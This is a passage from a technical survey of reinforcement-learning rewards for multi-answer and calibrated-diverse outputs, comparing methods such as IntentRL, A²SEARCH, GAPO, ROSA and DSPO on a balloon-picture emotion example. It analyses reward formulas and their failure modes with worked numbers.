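On Ambrosia, IntentRL reached 74% full coverage, while a prompted GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version, high reasoning effort) reached 16%. Part of this gap may come from conventions that a model can learn from the training data, such as which columns a query should return. On AmbiQT, a set of database questions that IntentRL was not trained on, it reached 49%, compared with 9% for supervised training on Ambrosia and 38% for a prompted Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. So some of what IntentRL learned transfers to unfamiliar data, but its lead over a much larger prompted model was smaller there.

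Repeated sampling did not produce the same sets. When the prompt asked for one answer to an Abg-CoQA question, a single response covered all the accepted answers 11% of the time, and ten pooled responses did so 19% of the time. The interpretations also explain why the answers differ. Three human annotators judged whether each interpretation fitted its answer, and about 90% of their judgements were positive. A similar response to the balloon might connect joy with the open sky and fear with the drop below.

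### F1 as the reward

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²SEARCH*, use one formula for every question, so the program doesn't have to sort questions into ambiguous and clear. Their model answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. A response with an invalid format earns 0 and a valid one with no accepted answer earns 0.1. Otherwise the reward is

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,(1 - F1)$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$. On the balloon, "joy" would earn 0.80, "joy, awe" 0.92, all three accepted emotions 1, and the list of six 0.87.

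The value of $\alpha$ controls how much reward the model loses by guessing. At 0.2, any list with one accepted answer earns at least 0.8, while a list with none earns 0.1, so finding at least one right answer matters far more than avoiding wrong ones. In training, the model soon learned to list many answers. At 0.8, it settled on almost exactly one answer per question, partly because most training questions have only one. The chosen value of 0.4 led to a moderate number of answers.

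The training data needed extra answers because the original datasets list only one acceptable answer per question. Five existing search models each attempted 49,938 questions 16 times. Four commercial language models then judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each new answer, and the researchers kept an answer if at least three of the four agreed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the kept answers and accepted 96%. The process produced alternative answers for 19% of the questions.

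On four benchmarks of multi-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for a baseline trained on the same questions with only the original answers. The gain is more impressive because the benchmarks mostly accept one answer and can count a valid alternative as an error. The model also varied how many answers it listed. Across eight benchmarks, it gave a single answer to 75% of questions. It averaged 2.3 answers on MuSiQue, where Zhang and colleagues found the most ambiguity, and about 1.3 on some of the others.

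### Overton pluralism

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) rewards a model for covering the range of reasonable views in one response. This aim is called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. The data are social and moral situations, each with at least five reference perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people.

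Perspectives are sentences, so the program needs to recognise the same view in different words. It uses a small model tuned to measure similarity of meaning. A generated perspective and a reference match if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity is at least 0.70, and each can match only once. Performance depended heavily on accurate matching. On situations with five references, a version without the tuned model or the one-to-one rule scored 30 on the main test, compared with 55 for the full method.

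The reward has two main parts, and both rise in steps:

- Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches. Any match earns 0.3, and the reward rises by 0.3 at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% coverage, up to 1.5.
- Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the response divided by the total number. It earns 0.3 if all are distinct, 0.2 if more than 80% are, 0.1 if more than 60% are, and otherwise nothing.

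A correct format adds up to 0.2. The steps make the reward less sensitive to small errors in the similarity scores, but progress within a step does not increase the reward.

Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer during training, as the model raised its coverage by writing more. Adding the reward made their length level off and raised the share of distinct perspectives from 91% to 98% on situations with five references, with no loss of coverage. Making uniqueness as important as coverage raised the share only to 99% and cut the main test score from 55 to 44.

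But a uniqueness reward penalises repetition and not error. The table below applies each method's reward to the balloon, treating the three accepted emotions as the references. It leaves out the format bonus, and it assumes that IntentRL's data mark the picture as ambiguous. (IntentRL's prompt allows only five answers, but a list with two wrong emotions would also earn 1.)

| Answer set | IntentRL | A²SEARCH | Overton reward |
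|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| joy, awe | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| joy, awe, fear | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| joy, awe, fear, disgust, anger, sadness | 1 | 0.87 | 1.8 |

Only A²SEARCH's reward makes the list of six worse than the list of three. Penalising extra answers may matter less for moral questions, where a view missing from the references can still be reasonable, but it would matter for a model that tells people a balloon picture looks disgusting. *EAGER* (2026), a method for extracting events from text, penalises extra answers more directly by adding a reward that starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the number of answers beyond the accepted number. With three accepted emotions, a fourth answer would reduce this reward to 0.67 and a sixth to 0. A second reward, for producing enough answers, stops the model from giving too few.

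The main test by Fu and colleagues measures how strongly the generated text implies each reference perspective, on a scale up to 100. Qwen2.5-3B scored 27 when prompted to give several views and 47 after training. GPT-5.4 scored 39 with the same kind of prompt. The references resemble the training data in style and origin, which favours the trained models. A second benchmark uses opinions that real people wrote on 60 questions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 on it, while the best trained model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.43, up from 0.34 when only prompted. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers gave their models supervised training on 16,000 example responses, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of both stages.

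### Ambiguous questions and subjective ones

Of these tasks, only the social and moral situations are subjective. In DDXPlus and HotPotQA-Modified, the model lacks information. More tests could narrow down the diagnosis in the first, and the missing paragraphs would settle the question in the second. Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia contain questions with several readings, each of which has a factual answer. The same is true of most questions in A²SEARCH. One asks which country a prince's mother came from, and the answer can be Württemberg, where she was a princess, or Germany, which Württemberg later joined. Another asks where someone died, and both the city and the palace within it are correct. A few questions are closer to matters of judgement, such as how the music of two electronic artists is similar.

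The difference affects how a reward should weight answers. If a question has two readings, both answers are fully correct and a user who clarifies the question needs only one of them, so it makes sense to weight them equally. But no clarification would remove the disagreement about the balloon, and equal weights treat an interpretation shared by 10% of people the same as one shared by 60%. Fu and colleagues' coverage also counts a rare perspective as much as a common one.

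The mechanics carry over more easily. Any reward for answer sets needs to match each accepted answer only once, to charge for wrong additions, and to work on a sensible mix of clear and contested items. For subjective items, one simple option that none of these methods uses is covered mass minus a fee $f$ for each answer:

$$R = \sum_{c \in P} p_c - f\,|P|$$

Adding an answer raises this reward only if more than a share $f$ of people chose it. With $f = 0.2$, the best list for the balloon is "joy, awe", which scores 0.5, while "joy" alone and "joy, awe, fear" each score 0.4. For the birthday party, "joy" scores 0.78 and "joy, awe" 0.59, so the best list is shorter when people agree. The program could use one fresh vote per visit instead of the shares, as long as it doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. The model would still answer "joy, awe" for the balloon if the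 split were 45/45/10, so users who want the proportions would need the model to state a distribution or a confidence for each answer.

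## Diversity that tracks people and diversity that does not

Some rewards encourage varied answers without using any data about people. They give a response more credit when it differs from the model's other responses to the same prompt. Such a reward can move the distribution of the model's answers closer to that of people's answers on some items and further from it on others.

### Dispersion and calibrated diversity

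Dispersion is a property of the model alone. It can be measured by entropy or by the probability that two independent answers to the same question differ, $1 - \sum_c q_c^2$. Neither measure requires data on how people see the picture.

Calibrated diversity compares the model with people, one item at a time. If $p_x$ is the annotator distribution for item $x$ and $q_x$ is the model's distribution of answers, the model's error over $N$ items is

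$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_x TV(p_x, q_x)$$

and its diversity is perfectly calibrated when this is zero. The distance comes first and the averaging second.

Two pictures are enough to show the difference between the two ideas. People split 60/30/10 between joy, awe and fear on the balloon picture, but everyone chooses joy for a picture of a puppy licking a laughing child.

| Answers | Balloon | Puppy | Average entropy (bits) | TV, balloon | TV, puppy | Average TV |
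|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60/30/10 | 100/0/0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always joy | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 33/33/33 | 33/33/33 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Varied on the wrong picture | 100/0/0 | 60/30/10 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The uniform model is closer to people than the always-joy model on the balloon, but much further from them on the puppy. Even its advantage on the balloon depends on which options are offered. If disgust, anger and sadness were added, a uniform model would be 0.57 away from people, further than the always-joy model.

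The last row shows how summary statistics can mislead. This model's average entropy is exactly the same as people's, and its pooled answers to the two pictures also match theirs exactly, at 80% joy, 15% awe and 5% fear. Yet it is twice as far from people as the model with no variety, because it varies its answers to the picture people agree on and repeats one answer for the picture they disagree on.

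Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, proposed measures that are calculated for each item. Two of them are the total variation distance used above and the entropy error, which is the entropy of the model's distribution minus the entropy of people's. For the model in the last row, the entropy error is −1.30 on the balloon and +1.30 on the puppy, which average to zero. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute value for each item before averaging, which gives 1.30 here. The entropy error still does not detect when a model swaps the probabilities of awe and fear, so total variation is the stricter test.

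Baan and colleagues also show what happens when a single adjustment changes the spread on every item. They applied temperature scaling to a RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the usual calibration error, measured against majority labels, fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The average total variation distance from the hundred annotators only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer items on which the classifier was badly wrong, but also fewer on which it was almost exactly right. (A classifier that reproduced the annotators' proportions perfectly would have had a calibration error of 0.25 on the usual measure, worse than the unadjusted RoBERTa.)

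Baan and colleagues call their total variation measure a proper scoring rule, but this holds only if the comparison is with the true proportions. Against a single vote $y$, the distance is $1 - q_y$. For the balloon, its expected value is 0.40 if the model always answers joy and 0.54 if it matches people's proportions, so the measure favours always answering joy. An evaluation with only a few votes per item should use the squared difference, which doesn't have this bias.

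### Pull and push

The squared distance behind the witness advantage shows what a plain diversity reward leaves out. Multiplying out the squared maximum mean discrepancy that Arabi and colleagues use gives

$$\sum_c (q_c - p_c)^2 = \sum_c q_c^2 \;-\; 2\sum_c q_c p_c \;+\; \sum_c p_c^2$$

Each sum is the probability that two answers match. In the first, both answers come from the model. In the second, one comes from the model and the other from a randomly chosen person. In the third, both come from people, so training can't affect it. The distance falls as the model's answers match people's more often and each other less often.

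The same balance can be written as a reward for answer $c$:

$$r_c = p_c - \lambda q_c$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the push. Leaving aside sampling noise and the KL penalty, training comes to rest when all the answers still in use earn the same reward and no unused answer would earn more. For different versions of the reward, this happens at:

| Pull | Push ($\lambda$) | Balloon | Puppy | TV, balloon | TV, puppy |
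|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' shares | 0 | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Annotators' shares | 0.5 | 80/20/0 | 100/0/0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Annotators' shares | 1 | 60/30/10 | 100/0/0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotators' shares | 2 | 47/32/22 | 67/17/17 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| None | any | 33/33/33 | 33/33/33 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Hard label "joy" | 2 | 67/17/17 | 67/17/17 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The reward is linear without the push, and the model always answers "joy". Removing the pull instead makes the reward independent of the picture, so the model spreads its answers evenly for every picture. When both are present, the model matches people's distribution of answers only if the push and pull are equally strong.

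The last row matters most in practice because it describes the common recipe of a correctness reward plus a diversity bonus. Joy earns $1 - 2q_{\text{joy}}$ and awe earns $-2q_{\text{awe}}$, and these are equal when joy's share is 0.5 larger than awe's. The resulting split is 67/17/17, whether the label came from a 60% majority or from everyone. This matches label smoothing that spreads half of the label's probability over the three emotions. If $\lambda$ is 1 or less, the bonus doesn't change where training ends up, since always answering joy is still best. So a diversity bonus on top of a hard label gives either no spread or the same spread for every picture with that label.

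### Entropy bonuses and distance bonuses

An entropy bonus can reproduce people's proportions when the rest of the reward is the logarithm of each answer's share, as in Xiao and colleagues' derivation, but not when the reward comes from a hard label. With a bonus weight of 0.5, a model rewarded for "joy" would give that answer about 79% of the time and each of the other two about 11%, for both the balloon and the puppy. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise note that an entropy bonus can restore spread among their languages but does not specify the proportions. They add that the bonus acts on tokens, not categories. A model could therefore earn it by alternating between "joy" and "a feeling of joy".

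Distance bonuses are meant to avoid that loophole by comparing meanings. A program turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rewards responses whose embeddings lie far apart. When some answers resemble each other, this reward can favour a model that leaves out a common answer. Suppose people's answers split 60/30/10 between joy, awe and fear. The distance between joy and fear is 0.5, and awe lies between them, 0.15 from joy and 0.2 from fear. The average distance between two answers is 0.13 for people's split and 0.19 for an even one. It is highest, at 0.25, for a model that answers joy half the time and fear the other half, and never awe. That model is 0.40 away from people's split, as far as a model that always answers joy.

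### GAPO: variety with a uniform target

Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO) is the clearest example of a push that works. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, started from a simple failure. Asked to pick one country from a list, ChatGPT-4o chose Japan 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it 87% of the time. For a list of $L$ valid options, their reward for naming option $v$ is

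$$R = 1 - \left(f_v - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

where $f_v$ is the option's share of the valid answers in the group. An invalid answer gets −1.

The target share $1/L$ is the same for every valid option, so it cancels when GRPO compares one valid answer with another. The reward therefore favours valid answers that are rarer among the rollouts, and it penalises answers outside the list. If ten rollouts for the balloon matched people's proportions exactly, with six joy, three awe and one fear, the rewards would be 0.73 for joy, 1.03 for awe and 1.23 for fear. Training would then move the model away from those proportions and towards fear.

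A uniform target is right for the task GAPO was built for. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on random lists of 4 to 12 items and tested them on ten lists from new categories. The trained models' answers had a Jensen-Shannon divergence from a uniform distribution of less than 0.1, compared with more than 0.3 for every model without the training. Answers also became more varied on prompts with no list. When asked 500 times to name something such as a city or a celebrity, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24. On eight creative writing prompts, the average embedding distance between responses rose from 0.20 to 0.41. On school-level maths problems, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under more lenient matching, which suggests that the model's formatting changed more than its arithmetic.

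Anschel and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their reward, which assumes that all valid completions are equally valid. Mohri and colleagues, in their work on alignment games, show that a small change to the formula can give this kind of reward a target. One of their rewards for variety is $1 - \text{count}/K$, where count is the number of rollouts that gave the same answer and $K$ is the group size. Another is $\log Q - \log \hat\nu$, where $\hat\nu$ is the answer's frequency in the group and $Q$ is its share in any distribution the designer supplies. The target adds only one term to the formula, $\log Q$, but someone has to collect the data for it.

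### MultiRole-R1: a diversity reward for subjective questions

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, apply a diversity reward directly to questions without a single right answer. Their method, MultiRole-R1, has two stages. In the first, a model proposes several roles with contrasting opinions, such as people of different nationalities or moral outlooks, and reasons from each one. The researchers sample several answers per role, keep the most consistent one, and join the reasoning of different roles into one long text. They then fine-tune the model on 2,700 of these texts. In the second stage, GRPO trains it with the reward

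$$R = \delta R_{\text{acc}} + (1-\delta) R_{\text{div}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is accuracy. $R_{\text{div}}$ is the average of eight measures of variety in the wording, including vocabulary, sentence length, sentence patterns and the use of function words such as "the" and "of".

The training questions come from GlobalOpinionQA, BBQ (ambiguous questions that test for social bias) and ETHICS (moral dilemmas). For GlobalOpinionQA, the researchers had the full distribution of answers in each country. In their example, 69% of respondents in Belgium chose C and 21% chose A, while in France 54% chose A and 35% chose C. "For simplicity", they kept only the most common answer in each country, so the model gets full reward for answering C as a Belgian and A as a French person. If it always does so, its answers are 0.31 away from the Belgian distribution and 0.46 away from the French one. The model learns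 that countries differ, which is a coarse kind of calibrated diversity, but it gets no reward for learning that people within a country differ.

Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on the three training tasks rose by an average of 14.1% compared with ordinary prompting. Most of that gain comes from other parts of the method. The table shows the effect of each step separately on GlobalOpinionQA. The first two columns are averages over the four models. The third is the number of distinct answer options in one response, and Wang and colleagues do not say which model it comes from. The first row is an untrained model that a prompt forces to keep thinking from further perspectives.

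| Stage | Accuracy | Text diversity score | Distinct opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to think longer | 41.4% | 84.3 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on several roles | 48.2% | 82.7 | 1.91 |
| Then GRPO, accuracy reward only | 49.7% | 88.7 | 1.73 |
| Then GRPO, accuracy and diversity reward | 51.0% | 90.7 | 2.07 |

The diversity reward added just over one point of accuracy and increased the number of opinions from 1.73 to 2.07. But in both earlier steps, the text score and the number of opinions moved in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on roles nearly doubled the number of opinions while the text score fell slightly, and accuracy-only training raised the text score while reducing the number of opinions. The reward measures how varied the wording is, which is a poor proxy for how varied the opinions are.

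There is some evidence that MultiRole-R1 gives more varied opinions where variety is appropriate. Its responses contained an average of 2.07 opinions on GlobalOpinionQA, where the accepted answer depends on the role, and 1.44 on BBQ, where it doesn't. However, the BBQ figure had also risen, from 1.00, and this comparison is between whole datasets. Nobody checked whether, within GlobalOpinionQA, responses contained more opinions on the questions that people disagree about more.

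Wang and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.74 between accuracy and text diversity. The correlation is across training and prompting methods that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that one causes the other. Better evidence comes from sampling the 7-billion-parameter model five times per opinion question. The chance that at least one of the five answers was right fell during accuracy-only training and rose during training with the diversity reward. This suggests that the reward helped the model keep exploring, which is useful, but an answer still counted as right only if it was a country's most common one.

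The paper's proof that the diversity reward leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply to the reward it used. The proof covers a bonus whose total is the same for every response to a prompt, which GRPO would cancel when it subtracts the group's mean. $R_{\text{div}}$ is meant to differ between responses, so it can change which response is best.

The evaluation shows higher accuracy and more variety, but it does not test whether the diversity is calibrated. This would be easy to test because GlobalOpinionQA already contains the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. A program could sample a hundred answers from the model per country and question and compare their frequencies with those shares.

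### What a quality gate can and cannot do

A model can exploit a diversity reward by writing strange or bad answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA that guards against this with a quality threshold. The system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and the model answers each prompt once in each role. A response earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if a separate reward model scores it above the threshold. To set the threshold for each prompt, the researchers score five responses from the original model before training and choose a value somewhat above the lowest score. Every response also earns a reward for quality, with penalties for excessive length, switching language or breaking the format.

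Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. With no role in the prompt, its average accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The gate seems to be important, because a version trained for diversity alone gave the most varied responses but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in its roles. Simply adding quality and diversity together gave little variety at a low weight and damaged accuracy at higher ones.

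The gate lets some weak answers through. When the model reasoned before answering, the average distance between its responses on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one printed example, the prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model names *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles name that book, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The last four are real novels but not usual entries in such lists, and the model seems to have varied its answers by choosing titles that contain "night".

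Even a perfect gate would not reproduce the proportions of people who give each answer, because it only accepts or rejects answers. For the balloon, it could accept joy, awe and fear and reject disgust, anger and sadness. It would make the same decisions for a picture that split people 34/33/33 between joy, awe and fear. Once an answer is accepted, its popularity has no further effect on the diversity reward. If that reward is based on how often the model gives each answer, as in GAPO, the model ends up at 33/33/33 on both pictures.

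A gate based on annotators' votes could do better than one based on a general quality score. With a cut-off of 5% of the votes, the model would vary its answers on the balloon and always say joy for the birthday party. The proportions would still be wrong, with a total variation distance of 0.27 for the balloon and 0.02 for the party. The diversity term needs a target distribution to get the proportions right as well. Kulkarni and colleagues tried combining a gate with a target in one version of MaD-RL, which multiplies the correctness reward by one plus a multiple of the distributional reward. Wrong answers get no reward, and the target sets the mix of correct ones.

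### Uncertainty about the reward

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, raise a more fundamental objection to diversity bonuses. Suppose answers A and B are right and C is wrong, and a rollout's reward is its correctness multiplied by the share of other rollouts that differ from it. A policy that splits evenly between A and C has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A policy that answers A 99% of the time and C otherwise has an expected reward of $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The policy that is wrong half the time scores about 25 times as high as the one that is almost always right. An even split between A and B earns the highest expected reward, 0.5, but training passes through imperfect policies on the way there, and the reward can favour a worse policy over a better one.

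MoDA's gate reduces this problem but does not remove it. A wrong answer receives no diversity reward, but MoDA measures a right answer's distance from all five other answers, including the wrong ones. A right answer can therefore receive a larger reward when the others are wrong.

Their alternative, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), has no diversity term. It starts from the idea that variety is a rational response to not knowing which reward applies. The program samples $n$ answers, draws a reward function at random from a distribution of them, and scores the group by its best answer under that function. Applied to the balloon, each reward function is a person who accepts only their own reading. The objective is then the chance that at least one of the $n$ answers satisfies a randomly chosen person:

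$$\sum_c p_c \left[1 - (1 - q_c)^n\right]$$

Repeating joy adds nothing for the people who see awe, so some variety helps. Where everyone agrees, the best policy gives the one answer they all accept. In the example with A, B and C, where either right answer is equally likely to be the one wanted and $n = 4$, the policy that nearly always says A scores 0.50 and the half-wrong policy scores 0.47, so the two are ranked correctly.

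ROSA therefore passes the main part of the two-picture test. Its proportions are still a little off, and they depend on $n$. GX-Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best policy, from which these values follow:

| Answers sampled ($n$) | Balloon (people: 60/30/10) | Birthday party (people: 98/1/1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67/33/0 | 99/0.5/0.5 |
| 4 | 51/38/11 | 80/10/10 |
| 16 | 37/34/29 | 46/27/27 |

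With two answers, the objective expands to $2\sum_c p_c q_c - \sum_c p_c q_c^2$. The first term is the same as in the squared distance, but the second, which discourages concentrating on one answer, is now weighted by the share of people who chose each answer. With more answers per group, even rare readings are worth covering, and the policy spreads its probability more evenly. GRPO groups often contain 16 rollouts, and reusing that number here would give nearly even answers on the balloon and far too much variety on the party.

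GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on maths and small artificial tasks. In one experiment, four reward functions each accepted correct solutions of a different length. Ordinary training produced mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced all four lengths with no loss of accuracy. In another, eight simulated judges, only some of them reliable, scored each answer, and ROSA handled the noise better than ordinary training. Neither experiment used human disagreement, although annotators would fit the framework naturally.

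### When variety is enough

A supporter of plain diversity rewards can reply that calibration is often the wrong standard. For many prompts, no target distribution exists. Nobody has surveyed which shade of blue people name first, for example, and the results would be of little use to a designer who wants forty shades. In creative work, a user may want to escape people's habits. Before GAPO training, Qwen2.5-32B repeatedly responded to a request for a joke with the one about atoms making everything up. If a survey found that most people tell that joke too, a calibrated model would keep telling it.

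Sometimes the proportions have no meaning for the task. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) divides the credit for a correct diagnosis by the number of times it appears in the group of rollouts. If three rollouts name one correct diagnosis and a fourth names another, the first three get a third of a point each and the fourth gets a full point, so each distinct correct diagnosis earns one point in total. If a patient has two illnesses, a doctor has no reason to want one mentioned three times as often as the other.

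Variety can also improve training. GRPO learns from differences within a group of rollouts, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that without some pressure for diversity, the rollouts can become too alike to provide a useful signal. This pressure doesn't need a target distribution, because its purpose is to improve the answers the model eventually finds.

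These are good reasons to use a diversity reward for brainstorming, for search and for lists of equally good options. They don't apply to the balloon, where the question is how people feel and some answers are six times as common as others. We can still check a model trained only for variety, even though most pictures have no target. Votes on a few hundred pictures, some divisive and some not, would show whether the model's answers vary more on the divisive ones.

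## A test case: emotion recognition with a distributional prior

Diversity-Aware Subjective Policy Optimization (DSPO), which Ye and colleagues published in September 2026, is meant to supply the target that a plain diversity bonus lacks. It trains a model to recognise the emotion in a picture and rewards it for considering several plausible emotions, "without encouraging unconstrained dispersion". The reported results are good and include a direct comparison with people's answers. However, the reward formula controls the average of the emotions the model lists and does not limit their spread.

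### Emotions as coordinates

DSPO describes each emotion with three numbers: valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how activated or intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Dominance separates feelings that have similar valence and arousal, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*. Fear and anger, for example, are both unpleasant and agitated, but an angry person usually feels more in control.

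The numbers come from lexicons of rated words. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) built the best-known one, described in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, by asking 1,827 people in the United States to rate how they felt while reading individual words, on scales from 1 to 9. Most words have 18 to 30 ratings per dimension, and the lexicon gives the mean and standard deviation. People agreed most about valence, where the average standard deviation was 1.68, compared with 2.16 for dominance and 2.30 for arousal. DSPO also uses a lexicon from Canada's National Research Council (NRC). The current version, described in Mohammad's *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (2025), covers about 55,000 words and phrases on a scale from −1 to 1. Ye and colleagues do not explain how they put the two lexicons on a common scale.

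Coordinates let a program give partial credit for a near miss, such as "awe" for a picture labelled "joy". But averaging them can hide very different feelings. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) places joy at (0.48, 0.09, 0.46) and fear at (−0.44, 0.29, −0.44), in the order valence, arousal, dominance. Their average is (0.02, 0.19, 0.01), which is close to surprise at (0.07, 0.12, 0.02). With the coordinates in *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), contentment and sadness average to (−0.07, −0.10, −0.05), which is almost neutral.

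### A target that grows out of one label

Ye and colleagues use three picture datasets: EmoSet, WebEmo and Emotion6. For the first two, DSPO builds a target for each picture from its hard label and a caption. It looks up the label's mean $\mu_{\text{lex}}$ and spread $\sigma_{\text{lex}}$ in the lexicon. One model then writes a caption for the picture, and another predicts coordinates $\mu_{\text{cap}}$ from the caption. The target is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with

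$$\mu^* = \frac{\mu_{\text{lex}} + \mu_{\text{cap}}}{2}, \qquad \sigma^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{lex}} + \text{Var}(\mu_{\text{lex}}, \mu_{\text{cap}})}{2}$$

in each dimension. Ye and colleagues call it the emotional distribution prior.

Suppose the lexicon gives "joy" a valence of 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the caption model predicts 6 for a small balloon high above a canyon. The target's mean is 7. The variance of 8 and 6 is 1, so its spread is 1.25. (The formula averages a standard deviation with a variance, so the result depends on the rating scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same inputs would give a spread equivalent to 0.88.)

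The caption lets pictures with the same label have different targets. For example, a caption that mentions the long drop below the basket can move the balloon picture's target towards fear. But neither part of the spread measures how much people disagree about the picture. The lexicon's standard deviation measures how differently people feel about the word "joy", and the variance measures how far apart two estimates are. The only reactions to the picture that enter the target are the votes that chose the hard label.

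Emotion6 is the exception, since Ye and colleagues use its annotators' own distributions. Even for Emotion6, a single bell curve would summarize some disagreements poorly. If half the people felt joy and half felt fear, the curve would peak near surprise, which nobody felt.

### From a list of emotions to a reward

The model responds in four steps. It first gives the coordinates of a box around a region of the picture that triggers the emotion, then describes how a person would react. Next it lists $K$ different candidate emotions, normally five, with a short justification for each. Finally, it picks one category from the dataset's list. A single rollout therefore contains both an answer set and a single answer.

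To score the list, a program looks up each candidate's coordinates and averages them. It then measures the distance $D$ from this average to the target's mean, using the Mahalanobis distance, in which a gap counts for less along a dimension where the target is wide. The program repeats the measurement without candidate $k$ to get $D_{-k}$. The candidate's leave-one-out contribution is

$$\Delta_k = D_{-k} - D$$

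This is positive if removing the candidate would move the average away from the target. The diversity reward is

$$R_{\text{div}} = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\tau_c^2}\right) \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta_k}{\tau_d}\right)\right]$$

The first factor is 1 when the candidates' average is on target and falls towards 0 as the average moves away. The constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_d$ control how quickly the two exponentials change, and the paper does not report their values. The program adds up the contributions to give one reward per rollout, so GRPO gives no separate credit to a useful candidate.

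The weights $w_k$ are meant to reduce the credit for emotions that the picture does not support. The program blanks out the image features inside the cited box and measures how much the model's probability for each candidate emotion drops. It multiplies each drop by the share of the picture outside the box, so the model cannot gain by citing the whole picture. Suppose the box covers 20% of the balloon picture, and blanking it lowers the probability of "fear" from 0.30 to 0.10 and that of "joy" from 0.50 to 0.45. The adjusted drops are 0.16 for "fear" and 0.04 for "joy".

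A softmax with its own temperature turns these falls into weights that sum to 1. If "fear" and "joy" were the only candidates, a temperature of 0.1 would give them weights of 0.77 and 0.23, while a temperature of 1 would give 0.53 and 0.47, so the gate would have little effect. The paper does not report this temperature either. The average fall is also used as a small separate reward, $R_{\text{cf}}$.

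The total is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{cf}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{div}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final pick matches the hard label and 0 otherwise. The largest term is therefore the usual single-label reward, which pushes the final pick towards one category. The diversity reward applies only to the list of candidates, and no term directly rewards the model for varying its final pick as people vary their answers.

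### Opposite extremes

Suppose the model lists two candidates at the same distance $d$ from the target's mean, on opposite sides. Their average is exactly on target, so $D = 0$ and the first factor is 1. Removing either candidate leaves the other at distance $d$, so both contributions equal $d$ and the reward is

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \exp(-d/\tau_d)$$

This grows as the two emotions move apart. Two candidates that are both at the mean get zero reward, because removing either one leaves the average unchanged.

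The table gives the reward for several pairs along a single dimension. The target has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weights are equal, and both constants are 1.

| Positions of the two candidates | Average | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 0 | 0.39 |
| −1 and +1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| −3 and +3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0 and +1 | 0.5 | −0.11 |
| +2 and +3 | 2.5 | −0.01 |

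Another problem appears in the last two rows, where a pair far off target scores slightly better than a pair that includes the target's exact centre. When both candidates are on the same side of the mean, removing the nearer one increases the distance and removing the further one reduces it by the same amount. The exponential gives the reduction more weight, so the sum is negative. The first factor then shrinks this penalty as the average moves away from the target.

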